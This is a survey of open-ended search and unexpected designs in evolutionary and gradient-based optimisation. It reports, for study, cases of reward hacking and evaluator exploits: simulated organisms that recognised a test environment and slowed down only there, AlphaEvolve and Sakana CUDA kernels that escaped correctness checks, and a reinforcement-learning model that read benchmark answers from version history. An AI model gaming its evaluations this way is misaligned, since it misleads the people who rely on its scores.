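# Open-ended search and unexpected designs in large-scale evolutionary and gradient-based optimisation

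## Searching for designs, and when a search is open-ended

Design optimisation uses a computer program to find a design that a person would otherwise have to work out by hand. Somebody specifies how to score a design, and the program produces candidates, scores them and moves towards better ones. Most such programs are either gradient-based or evolutionary. Gradient-based methods calculate how the score would change if each adjustable number in the design changed slightly, then adjust all the numbers at once to improve the score. Developers train almost all neural networks this way, including large language models. Evolutionary methods, which are loosely based on Darwinian evolution, keep a population of candidates, alter them at random and let the better ones leave more descendants.

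Both families sometimes return designs that nobody foresaw. Some turn out to be discoveries, and others exploit a mistake in the scoring. A separate line of research began in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry. Its researchers ask why biological evolution has kept producing new forms for billions of years while the programs that imitate it tend to stop. Both subjects concern what a very large search will find and how much of that its designer can predict.

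### A small search problem

One puzzle is to join pairs of five points with as many lines as possible without closing a triangle or a loop of four lines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses the same puzzle with 50 points to explain automated search. With five points there are ten possible lines, each present or absent, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible drawings. These drawings make up the *design space*, the set of everything the search could in principle produce.

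The *objective function* is the rule that gives each drawing a score. Here, a drawing gains one point for each line and loses two for each triangle or four-line loop. The *evaluator* is the program that computes the score, and it can differ from the rule its author intended. Suppose it receives a drawing as a list of lines and counts the entries without checking for repeats. A list that contains the same line a hundred times then scores 100, although the drawing has only one line.

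A search also needs a rule for which designs are one step apart. In this puzzle, a step adds or removes one line. The design space, the scores and the step rule form a *landscape*, in which better designs are higher. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of a landscape in 1932 to describe evolving populations, according to *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019).

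The simplest search, hill-climbing, starts from any drawing and keeps taking steps that raise the score until no step does. The best result is a pentagon, with five lines, but the climb may end at a star, in which one point has lines to the other four. The star scores 4. Removing a line loses a point, and adding any line closes a triangle, which gains one point and loses two. The star is therefore a *local optimum*, a design that no single step improves although a better one exists further away. To reach a pentagon from the star, the search would have to remove two lines and add three others, and its first step would lower the score. Among the 1,024 drawings there are 12 pentagons and 65 local optima that score only 4.

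A computer can check all 1,024 drawings, so no search method is needed. But each further yes-or-no choice doubles the space. A hundred such choices give 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30 designs, and a computer that scored a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. The 50-point puzzle has 1,225 possible lines, so the number of possible drawings has 369 digits, yet each drawing has only 1,225 neighbours. *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008) describes the general case, in which strings of N binary digits make a space of 2^N designs, each with N neighbours. A search can therefore check all the neighbours of its current design with little computation, but it will visit almost none of the space. Which part it visits depends on where it starts and how it steps.

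### One step of each method

A problem with two adjustable numbers, x and y, is enough to compare the two families. The score is an error, E = (x − 3)² + 4(y − 1)², which the search tries to minimise. The best design is x = 3, y = 1. Both methods start at x = 0, y = 0, where the error is 13.

*Gradient descent* uses the derivatives of E. The derivative with respect to x is 2(x − 3), which is −6 at the start, and the derivative with respect to y is 8(y − 1), which is −8. Both are negative, so raising either number lowers the error. The method multiplies both derivatives by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the results from x and y. The new design is x = 0.6, y = 0.8, with an error of 5.92.

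A simple *evolutionary algorithm* makes four copies of the starting design, adds random amounts to each, scores all five candidates and keeps the best two as parents of the next generation.

| Candidate | x | y | Error | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 0 | 13.00 | no |
| Child 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.69 | yes |
| Child 2 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 14.92 | no |
| Child 3 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 19.40 | no |
| Child 4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 9.25 | yes |

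The gradient step used the slope at a single point, which supplies one number for every parameter. A network with a billion parameters gets a billion such numbers per step. The evolutionary step used only the order of five scores. Five candidates can come in 120 different orders, so the generation supplied less than seven bits of information, and it would have supplied no more had the design had a billion parameters. In return, the evolutionary algorithm asks much less of the problem. It needs no derivative, so it works on the drawing puzzle, where a line is either there or not. It also holds several different designs at once. (Evolution strategies, a third method, move a single design by a score-weighted average of many random perturbations.)

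This example has a single smooth valley. On rougher landscapes, both methods can settle in a local optimum, and gradient descent can slow down near a saddle point, a flat place from which some directions lead up and others down.

When the designs are computer programs, most random changes to the text break them, so some recent systems have a large language model make the changes. The model receives a few of the better-scoring programs and writes altered versions. Georgiev and colleagues tried one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, an evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the system uses the higher-scoring ones in the next round.

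This also changes the candidates in the 50-point puzzle from drawings to programs that produce drawings. Georgiev and colleagues think this helps because the best drawing, known as the Hoffman–Singleton graph, can be described by a short program, while the many local optima may have no simple program. The choice of design space therefore strongly affects which designs are easy to find.

### A definition of open-endedness

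The drawing puzzle has a best answer, and a search that reaches it is finished. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe typical runs of evolutionary algorithms as lasting perhaps a couple of days before they converge on a solution or get stuck. They contrast these runs with evolution on Earth, which has behaved like a single run that never finished.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) turned the contrast into a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, programs or game strategies. An observer uses a statistical model to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes the average over the system's randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if two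 conditions hold.

- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability*: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any moment, something harder to predict would always still be on its way. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. Some invented errors show the pattern:

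| Artifacts seen | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 | Error on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability.

If novelty or learnability were enough on its own, the wrong systems would count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues imagine a television that keeps switching to a new, arbitrary kind of random noise. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the television isn't learnable, because seeing more past channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one. (Noise of one fixed kind fails on novelty instead. The viewer soon learns its statistics, and after that no later picture is harder to predict than any other.) A solved game also fails on novelty. If an observer already knows perfect play in Go and tries to predict how often a Go program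 will beat it, no version of the program will surprise them, however much the program improves.

The Go case also shows that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. Strong human players find its successive versions hard to predict and can learn from them, so for them it is open-ended. An average player eventually can no longer learn from new versions, so for that player it is not. Hughes and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that experiments can test whether a system is open-ended once the observer is specified. They require only that the observer choose the measure of error in advance, without knowledge of the system.

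Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if the conditions hold up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Even with that many variants, novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

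The definition's learnability condition is too strict, because a single unlucky artifact that raises the error violates it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which such a rise need only be improbable. The novelty condition is quite lenient, because it requires the error to keep reaching new highs but allows the increases to be small. Errors that rise from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 would pass. Meeting the definition also doesn't show that a search has covered its space. For example, other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

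A more basic objection is that new and learnable designs need not be better. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) instead proposes measuring how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. The paper calls an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that this required information grows in proportion to time. A choice among a fixed, finite set of actions can never qualify, because the information needed is limited. Identifying the best of 1,000 actions, for example, takes about ten bits, and knowing more doesn't raise the reward. The paper's example of an open-ended environment has infinitely many switches, each with an unknown effect on the reward. Switches lower the reward on average, so the agent must keep learning which ones are worth turning on. The theory has so far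 been worked out only for simple choice problems of this type, and it provides no ready test of whether a search over programs or networks is open-ended.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports on simulated societies of language-model agents that produce written artifacts. Two conditions had higher novelty rates but lower complexity scores (0.63 and 0.60, against 0.68 in the standard condition), and the extra novelty reflected noisier text. Researchers who count new designs therefore also need to measure separately whether those designs build on one another or do anything useful.

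### The older definition: growing complexity

Artificial life researchers had mostly defined open-endedness by what a system produces, without reference to an observer. *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues), an account of a 2015 workshop, loosely describes an open-ended system as one that continually produces new organisms, and adds that some definitions also require the maximum complexity to rise. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) states the complexity condition exactly, requiring that for every time t there is a later time t′ at which the system's state is more complex than at t.

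Trivial systems pass this test. A program that prints every string of zeros and ones in order will always eventually print a more complex string, by common measures of complexity. Under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, the same program no longer counts as open-ended once the observer has worked out the rule. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues fix their version of the test by adding that complexity must not fall significantly along the way.

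Artificial life systems have struggled to achieve convincing open-endedness. Tierra and Avida, two worlds of evolving computer code, produced a rich diversity at first and then petered out, according to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*. Another world, Geb, passed a statistical test of open-endedness, but Stanley and colleagues thought such systems still obviously fell far short of nature. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no consensus on whether continual novelty is enough for open-endedness or whether complexity must also be able to grow without limit.

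Some researchers care more about whether the design space itself grows. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, observe that machine learning explores a space of fixed size, whereas evolution enlarges its space as it proceeds. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, make a similar distinction for AI. They count a new building block, such as a concept or a reusable piece of code, as generative if it shortens the solutions to a family of tasks by more than its own length and makes some tasks solvable within a search budget that was previously too small. Because the second condition depends on the search budget, the distinction between fixed and growing spaces is less sharp than it sounds. The space of all programs up to a given length never grows, but a useful new function still changes which of those programs a search of a given size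 will try.

### Three senses of "unexpected"

People call the result of a search unexpected in three senses, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A design may be *unforeseen by its designer*. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and stress that it is subjective to the experimenter. A better-informed colleague might have predicted the result. Hindsight also makes most surprises look more predictable than they were, which is a reason to record predictions before the run.

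A design may be *unforeseeable in principle*, which is a claim about mathematics rather than about what anyone knows. For many computer programs, no general method can determine the outcome without running them. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove, for three measures of complexity, that a computable system whose complexity keeps growing in their stronger sense must be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can work out in general which of its future states will be the complex ones. Results like this concern processes that run forever. A real search stops after a finite number of steps, so anyone can learn its result by rerunning it with the same random choices. It remains an open question whether that result could be found with less computation.

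Finally, a design may be *unwanted*. The list that repeats one line a hundred times is an *exploit*, meaning that it scores well through a flaw in the evaluator but does nothing the designer asked for. Georgiev and colleagues met this "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. Some problems required a condition to hold everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at a limited set of points, and the search found candidates that exploited the gap. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve programs that got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data.

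Whether a design was foreseen is separate from whether it was wanted. An engineer may expect a search to exploit an evaluator with loopholes, and a mathematician may be delighted by a construction that nobody foresaw.

### The questions and the evidence

Running the same search with more and more computation gives the most direct evidence of whether large searches keep producing new designs. Long experiments on living populations also help, because evolution in the laboratory can continue for far more generations than most computer studies attempt. Theorems about landscapes can establish when a search must stall and how long it may take to get past a local optimum.

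Only controlled experiments that run evolutionary and gradient methods on the same problem, with comparable budgets, can settle whether they find different designs. A striking design from one method reveals little about what the other would have found.

Theory, experiments and case reports all bear on how far the designer can predict or control the result. Mathematical theory can set limits on what can be predicted without running the search. Repeated runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices, show how much of a result is due to chance. Tests of forecasting compare predictions with what the search later returns, and tests of steering change the objective or the evaluator and record whether the result changes as intended. Case reports, the oldest kind of evidence, show that unforeseen designs and exploits occur, but not how often, because people rarely write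 up runs that went as planned.

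## Case reports of unexpected designs

The main collection of case reports comes from Lehman and colleagues. They asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution, the study of evolving programs, circuits and simulated creatures. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions and made the contributors co-authors. They sorted the anecdotes into four classes: scores that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, bugs that evolution exposed, solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resemble biology.

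### Anecdotes from digital evolution

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks that drove the joints. To get them to walk, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Falling turned a tall body's potential energy into speed, and some creatures somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began, so that falling no longer counted toward the score.

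Charles Ofria ran into a subtler problem with digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves and mutate. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and therefore copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations instead, so he tried to stop copying speed from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

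Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them, while copying quickly everywhere else. Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment, so that organisms could not use them to recognise the test. This helped, but speeds kept rising because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and survivors could then copy faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, while the experiment ran, any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. This worked, presumably because he was now measuring the advantageous behaviour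 directly instead of sampling it in a separate environment.

Evolutionary search can also exploit bugs in simulators. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, where the plane hooks a cable attached to two drums. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's storage and the simulator recorded it as zero.

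A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The network found a sequence of moves that completed the first level but triggered a bug that kept the game from advancing to the next. The platforms blinked and the score kept climbing, which raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. The original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

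Other surprises were legitimate solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they evolved a large repertoire of gaits in simulation. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best design found in each of many behavioural categories, an approach known as quality-diversity. Here the categories were defined by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. One category required that no foot ever touch the ground, and the team thought no gait could do this. But the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

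Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. In the textbook solution, each light sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers smoothly to the source. Many of the evolved robots instead reached the light by spinning in eccentric loops. Later analysis showed that settings that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the design space, whereas the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. Spinning also coped better with high speeds and with differences between individual robots.

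The anecdotes about biology mostly concern systems with no explicit goal. Tom Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra, his world of self-copying programs, before anything interesting happened. The first time it ran without crashing, it produced parasites. These programs lacked copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, so they were shorter and faster to copy.

In Avida, a similar system, some organisms doubled their genomes, as living things sometimes do. A normal organism copies its instructions in a loop. After each copy, it checks whether that was the last instruction and stops if so. A mutation added a second copy instruction to the loop, so the check ran only after every second copy. In a genome of 51 instructions, for example, the check would run after the 50th copy and the 52nd, missing the end of the genome. The organism would then copy the genome a second time and stop after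 the 102nd copy.

### An evolved circuit and an evolved antenna

Most of these cases took place in simulations, where a surprising result may reflect a mistake in the simulated physics. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, instead used a physical field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections can be changed by loading a new configuration. An evolutionary algorithm generated configurations, and each configuration's score was the chip's measured performance.

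The task was to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the circuit had no clock and no external components. That makes the task awkward for a conventional designer, because the signals differ only in timing (a cycle lasts 1 ms at 1 kHz and 0.1 ms at 10 kHz) and digital chips usually measure time with a clock. After 5,000 generations, the evolved circuit separated the two signals perfectly.

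Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. It occupied a 10 × 10 array of cells, many of which turned out to be unnecessary. When he disabled cells that had no connection to the main circuit, assuming they could not matter, performance got worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling", which is an incomplete explanation. They also report that the circuit worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip.

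The score in Thompson's experiment did not measure whether a circuit would work on another chip or on a hot day. Digital designers normally ignore the analogue quirks of individual cells because they want designs that work on every copy of a chip. Thompson's search had no such restriction and used whatever affected the measurement. The experiment shows that even without a simulator, what an experimenter measures can differ from what an engineer would want.

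The evolved antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission had to meet a full set of engineering requirements. Each of the mission's three small satellites needed an antenna for the X band, a range of microwave frequencies. The engineers chose the basic form, a bent wire. A simulator computed how each candidate would perform, and the fitness functions scored it against the requirements.

Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary algorithms to design an antenna for a NASA mission. One evolved a tree-structured set of instructions for constructing the wire, and the other evolved a list of numbers describing it. The team built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. The spacecraft's orbit then changed, which altered the antenna requirements. The team adjusted the algorithms, mostly the fitness functions, and designed, built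 and tested two new antennas within a month, according to Tech Briefs. NASA approved one of them, and the satellites launched with it on 22 March 2006. It was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

Engineers understood the antenna much better than Thompson's circuit in one important respect, even though its bent wire has no obvious pattern and may look just as strange. They could calculate how the antenna would behave before building it, and they then checked the calculation by testing the physical antenna. They didn't need to explain why each bend was where it was. When the orbit changed, the engineers changed the score and got a design that met the new requirements, which is also good evidence of control.

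### Gravitational-wave detectors designed by gradients

All the cases so far used evolutionary methods, which is unsurprising because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in that field. One of the best-documented gradient-based cases concerns gravitational-wave detectors. A detector such as LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two perpendicular four-kilometre arms and recombines them. A passing gravitational wave changes the arm lengths by less than the width of a proton, which slightly changes the recombined light. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better optical layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), published in *Physical Review X* in 2025.

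The number of possible layouts grows quickly as a design with one laser gains beam splitters and mirrors. With n beam splitters, each in one of two orientations, there are 2^n choices of orientation. The first beam splitter can go in one place, the second in three and the third in five, so there are 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1) ways to place them. The m mirrors can then go in any of 3n + 1 places, which gives C(3n + m, m) arrangements, the number of ways of choosing m things from 3n + m. For three beam splitters and mirrors combined, the cases n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 1 + 20 + 84 + 120 = 225 layouts. For five, there are 59,759, not counting layouts with closed loops.

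Gradient descent cannot choose directly between separate layouts, because a mirror is either present or absent, which leaves no gradient to follow. Krenn and colleagues avoided this problem by using a grid of identical cells, each containing a beam splitter or a one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors. Each mirror's transmission can vary continuously, and a mirror that transmits everything is effectively absent, so the search can add or remove parts gradually. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers and a 5 × 5 grid has 463.

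Their optimiser, Urania, starts with a pool of thousands of designs, many of them random. It picks designs, favouring the better ones, then adds a little noise to each and improves it with BFGS, a gradient method that also estimates how the slope is changing. Improved designs replace the originals, and a separate process removes parts that make no difference. Urania is a gradient method inside a population search, with selection much like that of an evolutionary algorithm. The group's website, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, describes the gradients as exact, but the 2023 paper lists as future work a simulator that could supply exact derivatives.

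The objective combined the detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies with penalties for too much laser power in the optics or at the detectors. For comparison, Krenn and colleagues took Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, and optimised more than 50 of its parameters for each target, so any remaining advantage had to come from the layout. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, they had at least 50 designs that beat this baseline (the paper gives both 50 and 59 as the total). The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the baseline. The number of observable events grows with the cube of sensitivity, so the design could detect almost 70 times as many.

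Understanding the designs took much longer than checking their scores. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari said the early outputs had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". The team simplified them, partly by hand, spent months working out what they did, and eventually explained three designs in detail. In the broadband design, light passes through an extra three-kilometre cavity on its way to the detector, which reduces quantum noise at low frequencies. The design for supernovae places a short cavity with 10-gram mirrors inside a ring. The light pushes on these mirrors, and their motion amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise.

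The paper relates the broadband design to a readout scheme that physicists had already proposed, and it calls the supernova design a new generalisation of a known effect, the optical spring. Most of the designs the team examined share an arrangement of the arms that resembles one the physicist Ronald Drever had suggested decades earlier. The search combined and extended known ideas in ways that no one had worked out. That is a substantial result, but it does not support Caltech Experimental Gravity's description of such mechanisms as entirely new physics ideas.

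The same project also produced an exploit. When the team scored sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania returned designs with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies, so they looked sensitive across a range in which they were mostly poor. The main search also left out thermal noise, which turned out to be unacceptably high in the simplified designs, and the team had to optimise them again with a minimum cavity length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. The evidence for these detectors still comes from simulation, and Caltech Experimental Gravity warns that adding other omitted effects, such as noise from the mirrors' suspensions, may change which layouts are best.

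Krenn's group found a smaller design while using software called PyTheus to look for a new way to do entanglement swapping, which links two particles that have never interacted. PyTheus represents an experiment as a network and repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to bring its output closer to the desired quantum state. It returned a layout simpler than the standard one, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was convinced it must be wrong. A mathematical analysis showed that the design was sound, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and found that it worked.

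Newer work on detectors mostly aims to reduce the computation needed for the search. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, a 2025 paper from Krenn's group, trains a neural network to imitate the slow simulator, uses it to propose designs, and then checks them with the simulator. Within hours, this method finds better designs than direct optimisation finds in five days. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) uses a differentiable simulator, so that gradient methods can take derivatives through the whole physical calculation, and scores each design at 100 frequencies.

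Engineers call this general approach inverse design. They specify the performance they want and compute a structure that provides it. The approach is well established for photonic devices, which guide light through tiny structures on a chip. In photonics, gradient-based optimisation usually shapes a single component, such as a filter or a coupler, whereas Urania rearranges a whole instrument.

### Faster GPU code, and a flaw in the evaluator

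In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an LLM-guided evolutionary search for faster GPU code. It evolves kernels, which are programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an Nvidia chip. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that they cheated. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana acknowledged the search had exploited a memory flaw in its evaluation program, which let some kernels escape the correctness check. Those kernels could be very fast because they didn't have to produce the right answer.

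Later that year the company published a revised system and a more careful evaluation. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Several language models receive up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and propose eight new ones. Other language models check the proposals for likely errors, and the four most promising run on a real GPU. The results go into an archive that supplies examples for the next round.

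Lange and colleagues first ran this system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, an existing benchmark, and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. After they removed tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels on the flawed tasks had apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some of the difference came from slow baselines rather than from kernels that exploited flaws in the tasks. The evaluation organisation METR had already found that some KernelBench tasks compared new kernels with needlessly slow PyTorch code, which inflates the speed-up of even a legitimate kernel.

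The team then built its own benchmark, which tests kernels under several starting conditions and input settings. The system still produced real improvements on this benchmark, up to 2.5 times for the forward pass, in which a network computes its output. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on input sizes the search had not used, but those for a more complex operation kept their advantage.

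Gradient-based training can find the same kind of flaw. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a reinforcement learning run at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, the model's score on a coding benchmark jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected an exploit. The task files still contained each project's version history, which included the answers.

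### Inventions, exploits and simulator errors

The cases can be sorted by what the designer could do with the result. A useful invention does the intended job, an exploit scores well without doing it, and in a simulator error the design depends on behaviour the simulator should not have allowed.

| Case | Optimiser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falling creatures | Evolutionary algorithm | Exploit |
| Organisms that stopped copying in the test | Natural selection among programs | Exploit |
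| Carrier landing | Evolutionary algorithm | Simulator error |
| Q\*bert | Evolution strategies | Error in the game program |
| Elbow walking | MAP-Elites | Valid solution in simulation |
| Tone-detecting circuit | Evolutionary algorithm on a real chip | Met the test, but too fragile for general use |
| ST5 antenna | Two evolutionary algorithms | Useful invention, flown in space |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | BFGS with a pool of designs | Promising inventions in simulation, and an exploit of the scored frequencies |
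| Entanglement swapping | Repeated adjustment of continuous parameters | Useful invention, built and confirmed |
| GPU kernels | LLM-guided evolutionary search | Some useful inventions and some exploits |
| Coding benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Exploit |

Evolutionary and gradient-based methods have both produced useful inventions and exploits. The cases involving simulator errors all come from evolutionary work, but that may only reflect where the cases were collected. Gradient-based methods also run on simulators, and nothing in these cases suggests that they avoid these errors.

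The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by the physicists' own model of the forces. The search put all the atoms at the same point. This could be classed as a fault in the model, which allowed it, or in the objective, which did not forbid it. The physicists patched the model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Whether a repair holds matters more than how the fault is classed. Sims's repair held, while Ofria needed three attempts.

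The same search with the same optimiser can produce both inventions and exploits. The detector project yielded both, depending on how finely the team had sampled the frequencies. A designer therefore can't infer from a method's successes that its next high score will be real.

### What case reports leave out

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and then picked the best, so their collection is almost no evidence of how often surprises occur. Nobody knows how many experiments the contributors ran. If they ran 1,000 between them, the 90 submissions would mean that roughly one run in 11 produced a story worth sending in. If they ran a million, it would be one in 11,000.

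This makes too strong their conclusion that the number and variety of the anecdotes suggest surprise is common. The variety shows that surprises are not confined to one program or laboratory, but it cannot establish a rate. They acknowledge elsewhere that studying how common surprise is would take further work, such as a survey of researchers.

Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually report their final, successful experiments and leave out the exploits they had to fix. Exploits are therefore probably underrepresented in journals and overrepresented in collections of anecdotes. Audits avoid both biases by counting every case. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), for instance, examined 1,968 benchmark tasks for AI agents and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them.

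Another weakness of these anecdotes is that they rely on memory. Hindsight can make a surprise look obvious, and retelling can exaggerate it. A researcher who thought a result unlikely may remember, twenty years later, having thought it impossible. Few of the anecdotes include a prediction written down before the run. The elbow-walking robot comes closest, because the experiment already included the category that the team considered impossible.

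Case reports are much better at refuting claims of impossibility, because a single counterexample is enough. Professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. His evolutionary system then produced several workable table designs, and one of the tables has been in use for nearly two decades.

Case reports can also reveal mechanisms, especially when the experimenter changes something. In one study of learning, simulated agents had to discover which foods were poisonous, but the experimenters always alternated food and poison. Networks evolved that reversed their last response each time, regardless of what the food looked like. Randomising the order solved the problem, which is good evidence that the regular order had caused it. Ofria's sequence of fixes is informative for the same reason. Both experiments would support their explanations even if the results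 had surprised nobody.

### Does surprise only measure ignorance?

A sceptic could say that an algorithm only follows its instructions, so all these surprises come from designers failing to think those instructions through, not from the search. For many of the anecdotes this is right. Anyone who considered how a tall object could score well on average speed might have foreseen Sims's falling creatures. Watson and Ficici could have predicted the spinning robots by trying a few thousand random settings and seeing how many spun. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about evolution, although new simulations still sometimes surprise them.

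The objection is weaker when a whole field shares the ignorance. Aephraim Steinberg, a specialist in quantum optics, told Quanta Magazine that thousands of people had thought about LIGO for 40 years, so anything new that a search finds is something they all missed. Ordinary care by the designer would not have prevented that ignorance. However, the 40 years are weaker evidence than they seem, because physicists had thought hard about only a very small part of the space. Caltech Experimental Gravity estimates that people had explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in six decades of research. Some of the principles behind the new designs were also already in the literature.

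Surprise is thus a poor measure of what a search has achieved, since it depends on what the observer already knows. A design performs the same whether or not anyone expected it. The merger detector would still have a fourfold advantage over the re-optimised Voyager if Drever had sketched its layout in the 1980s, and Feldt's brakes would still destroy an aircraft if he had expected the overflow.

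## Theory: local optima and the time a search needs

A search that accepts only improvements stops at the first local optimum it reaches, and large design spaces contain enormous numbers of them. How much this matters depends on how good the local optima are and on whether uphill paths lead to the better ones. Some landscapes also have uphill paths so long that a search never reaches any optimum.

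### The NK model

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model in the late 1980s to study landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. A design is a string of N sites, each 0 or 1. Each site's contribution to the score depends on its own state and the states of K other sites. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, writes the score as the sum of these N contributions. Researchers usually choose the contributions at random, which takes 2^(K+1) numbers per site, one for each combination of its own state and the K others.

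With K = 0, every site has one state that is better regardless of the states of the other sites. There is a single optimum, and any uphill search reaches it in at most N steps. With K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every site, so changing one site replaces all the contributions with new random numbers. The scores of neighbouring designs are therefore independent.

On such a fully random landscape, the scores of a design and its N neighbours are independent draws, so each of the N + 1 designs is equally likely to have the highest score. A design is a local optimum if it scores higher than all its neighbours, which therefore has probability 1/(N + 1). The expected number of local optima among all 2^N designs is 2^N/(N + 1).

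| | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Chance that a design is a local optimum | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 |
| Expected number of local optima | 93 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
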